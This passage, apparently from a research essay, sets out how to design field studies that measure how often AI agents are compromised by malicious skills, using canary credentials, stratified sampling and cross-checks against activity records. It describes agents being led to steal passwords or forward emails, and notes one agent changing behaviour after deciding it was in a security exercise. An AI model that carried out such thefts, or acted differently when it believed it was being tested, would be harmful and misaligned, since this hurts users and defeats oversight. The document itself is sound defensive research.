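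The error can go the other way if real attackers are clumsier than the researchers. It would help to have several outside teams write the tests, and to copy some from attacks that reviewers find in the activity records.

### How many agents the study needs

The overall canary sensitivity is the chance that a compromise causes a canary to fire during the study. The number of agent-years needed is:

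agent-years = firings wanted ÷ (yearly compromise rate × canary sensitivity)

If outsiders compromise 1% of agents a year and the sensitivity is 10%, getting 20 firings on average requires:

20 ÷ (0.01 × 0.10) = 20,000 agent-years

That could mean 20,000 agents for one year or 10,000 for two. With 20 firings, the 95% confidence interval for the compromise rate would run from about 0.6% to 1.5%, assuming no false firings and a sensitivity of exactly 10%. If researchers had estimated the sensitivity from 20 firings in 200 trial thefts, the rate's relative standard error would rise from 22% to about 31%.

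A small study would reveal very little. With no firings in 1,000 agent-years, the upper limit from the rule of three is 3 ÷ (0.10 × 1,000), or 3% a year. If the true rate were 1% a year, the expected number of firings would be one, and there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing none.

After the Montreal trial, Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues recommended testing each antivirus product with at least 200 people for at least four months. For AI agents, that minimum would be only about 67 agent-years. That may be enough to study something as common as malware, but under the assumptions above, canaries would fire an average of 0.07 times.

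Making the canaries more convincing is probably the cheapest way to shrink the study. If this raised the sensitivity from 10% to 20%, researchers would need half as many agent-years.

### Sampling high-risk users more heavily

Researchers can also save money by recruiting more users whose agents are likely to be compromised, for example because the agents have many skills and few approval requirements. In this invented example, 10% of users are high-risk, and a canary has a 10% chance of detecting a compromise, whatever the user's risk.

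| | High-risk users | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all users | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Compromised each year | 7.3% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Ordinary sample, agent-years | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Ordinary sample, expected firings | 14.6 | 5.4 | 20 |
| Weighted sample, agent-years | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Weighted sample, expected firings | 29.2 | 2.4 | 31.6 |

The weighted sample has too many high-risk users, so its raw rate would be about 2.6%. To correct this, researchers multiply each group's rate by its true share of the population:

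(0.10 × 7.3%) + (0.90 × 0.3%) = 1%

Both samples have a relative standard error of about 22%, but the weighted one needs 40% fewer agent-years because most of the uncertainty in the ordinary sample comes from the small high-risk group.

The method loses only a little precision if the researchers guess wrong about who is at risk. If both groups had a rate of 1%, the weighted sample's relative standard error would be 32%, compared with 29% for an ordinary sample of 12,000. Getting the population shares wrong is worse because it biases the estimate. If high-risk users made up 20% of the population, the true rate would be 1.7%, but the calculation above would still give 1%.

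### When two methods disagree

Suppose the 10,000 agents that have only canaries give a weighted estimate of 1%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Suppose also that the 2,000 agents with full records give a weighted estimate of 3%, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The gap between the estimates is four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A standard way to combine estimates is to weight each by one divided by the square of its standard error. That gives 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 2.2%. This interval excludes both original estimates. Averaging has hidden that at least one assumption is wrong.

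The researchers should look at what the two methods found. Suppose they had measured the 10% canary sensitivity using malicious skills that steal passwords, but the activity records show that many real attackers only forwarded emails. Those attackers never touched a canary. Let c be the yearly rate of password theft and d the rate of other compromises. The canaries fired at a rate of 0.1%, so:

0.10 × c = 0.1%

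c + d = 3%

The solution is c = 1% and d = 2%. The canary estimate was about right for password theft, but the researchers had wrongly applied it to all compromises.

They can check this explanation because, if it is right, about a third of the compromises in the records should involve stolen passwords. If nearly all did, the explanation would be wrong. In that case, the reviewers may have been confirming compromises that hadn't happened, or real thieves may have been avoiding the canaries.

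A Bayesian analysis can do this with all the data at once if it allows a separate rate for each type of compromise and a separate sensitivity for each method and type. The test attacks provide evidence about the sensitivities, and the canary firings, reviews and user reports provide evidence about the rates. But if the model has only one sensitivity for canaries, its estimate will be misleading in the same way as the simple average. The researchers should therefore publish each method's estimate separately as well as the combined one.

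They should also publish the bounds that need the fewest assumptions. If investigators confirmed 24 compromised agents among the 12,000, at least 0.2% of the sample was compromised, however sensitive the canaries were.

### Warning participants

Researchers should warn the affected participant and others who have the same malicious skill, and report the skill to the registry. This will prevent some later compromises, so the measured rate may be lower than it would be without the study. Recording the date of every warning would let analysts calculate the rate before and after warnings.

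Helping participants can also change the product under study. In the field study that Lalonde Lévesque, Davis and colleagues describe in *Methodology for a Field Study of Anti-Malware Software*, the researchers sent the antivirus maker details of any infection its software couldn't remove. The company then updated the software on participants' laptops.

A warning doesn't have to reveal the whole canary. Dragos gave one provider only the first eight characters of a secret link. KBY Technologies reports that someone later posted the full link in a workplace chat, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. The post showed that someone had a stored copy. Agent researchers could do the same when they report a theft to a company that might have caused it, by disclosing only part of the canary.

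### When being watched changes behaviour

In the Montreal trial's exit survey, 43 of the 50 participants said they had not changed their behaviour. Two of the others had avoided potentially embarrassing activities, one had avoided online banking, and one had made himself use the laptop more. Some participants asked how to get infected, and the researchers told them to use their laptops normally. Payments should therefore depend on staying in the study, not on finding a compromise.

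Agents can read about the study too. If the consent form arrives by email, the agent may find it and become more suspicious of later messages, as Fiu did after it decided it was in a security exercise. Researchers should keep study messages out of any account the agent can read.

Participants may also become more careful once they learn about the test attacks. Researchers could send the tests to a random half of the participants and compare the number of real compromises in the two halves. With so few compromises, though, the comparison would detect only a large effect.

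### Who could run it

No single organisation can see everything the study needs, and most have a reason to prefer a particular answer.

| Organisation | What it can see | Why it might like a low rate | Why it might like a high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a hosted agent | Its customers, their settings and the agent's full records | Its product looks safe | It can sell extra protection |
| Model provider | Prompts and replies from many different agents | Its model looks resistant to attack | Customers may move to a newer model |
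| Email or cloud service | Messages delivered, files opened and logins | It faces less pressure to block attacks | It can justify restricting rivals' agents |
| Security company | Devices that run its software | Its existing customers look well protected | Demand for its products rises |
| Independent researchers | Whatever participants and companies share | Companies may keep giving them access | The result attracts attention and funding |

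Model providers could also help detect thefts that ordinary canaries miss. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) proposes hiding an identifier in a document so that a provider can recognise the document when someone submits it to a model. The identifier reveals nothing about the document's contents. This could catch a thief who uses AI to sort through stolen files but never logs in to anything. But a personal agent also sends its user's documents to a model, so the provider would have to ignore submissions from the user's own account. The method would miss thieves who run a model on their own computers.

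The best arrangement is probably for independent researchers to lead the study while companies supply customer lists and records. Even independent researchers may depend on a company with an interest in the result. For example, Trend Micro helped fund the Montreal trial of its own antivirus product, although the researchers still published the threats the product missed.

The researchers should publish their definitions and analysis plan before they see any results, and no company should be able to veto publication. An agent maker might want to block a study that finds a high compromise rate, and a security company might want to block one that finds a low rate. If either could, the published studies would be biased as a group even if each was accurate.
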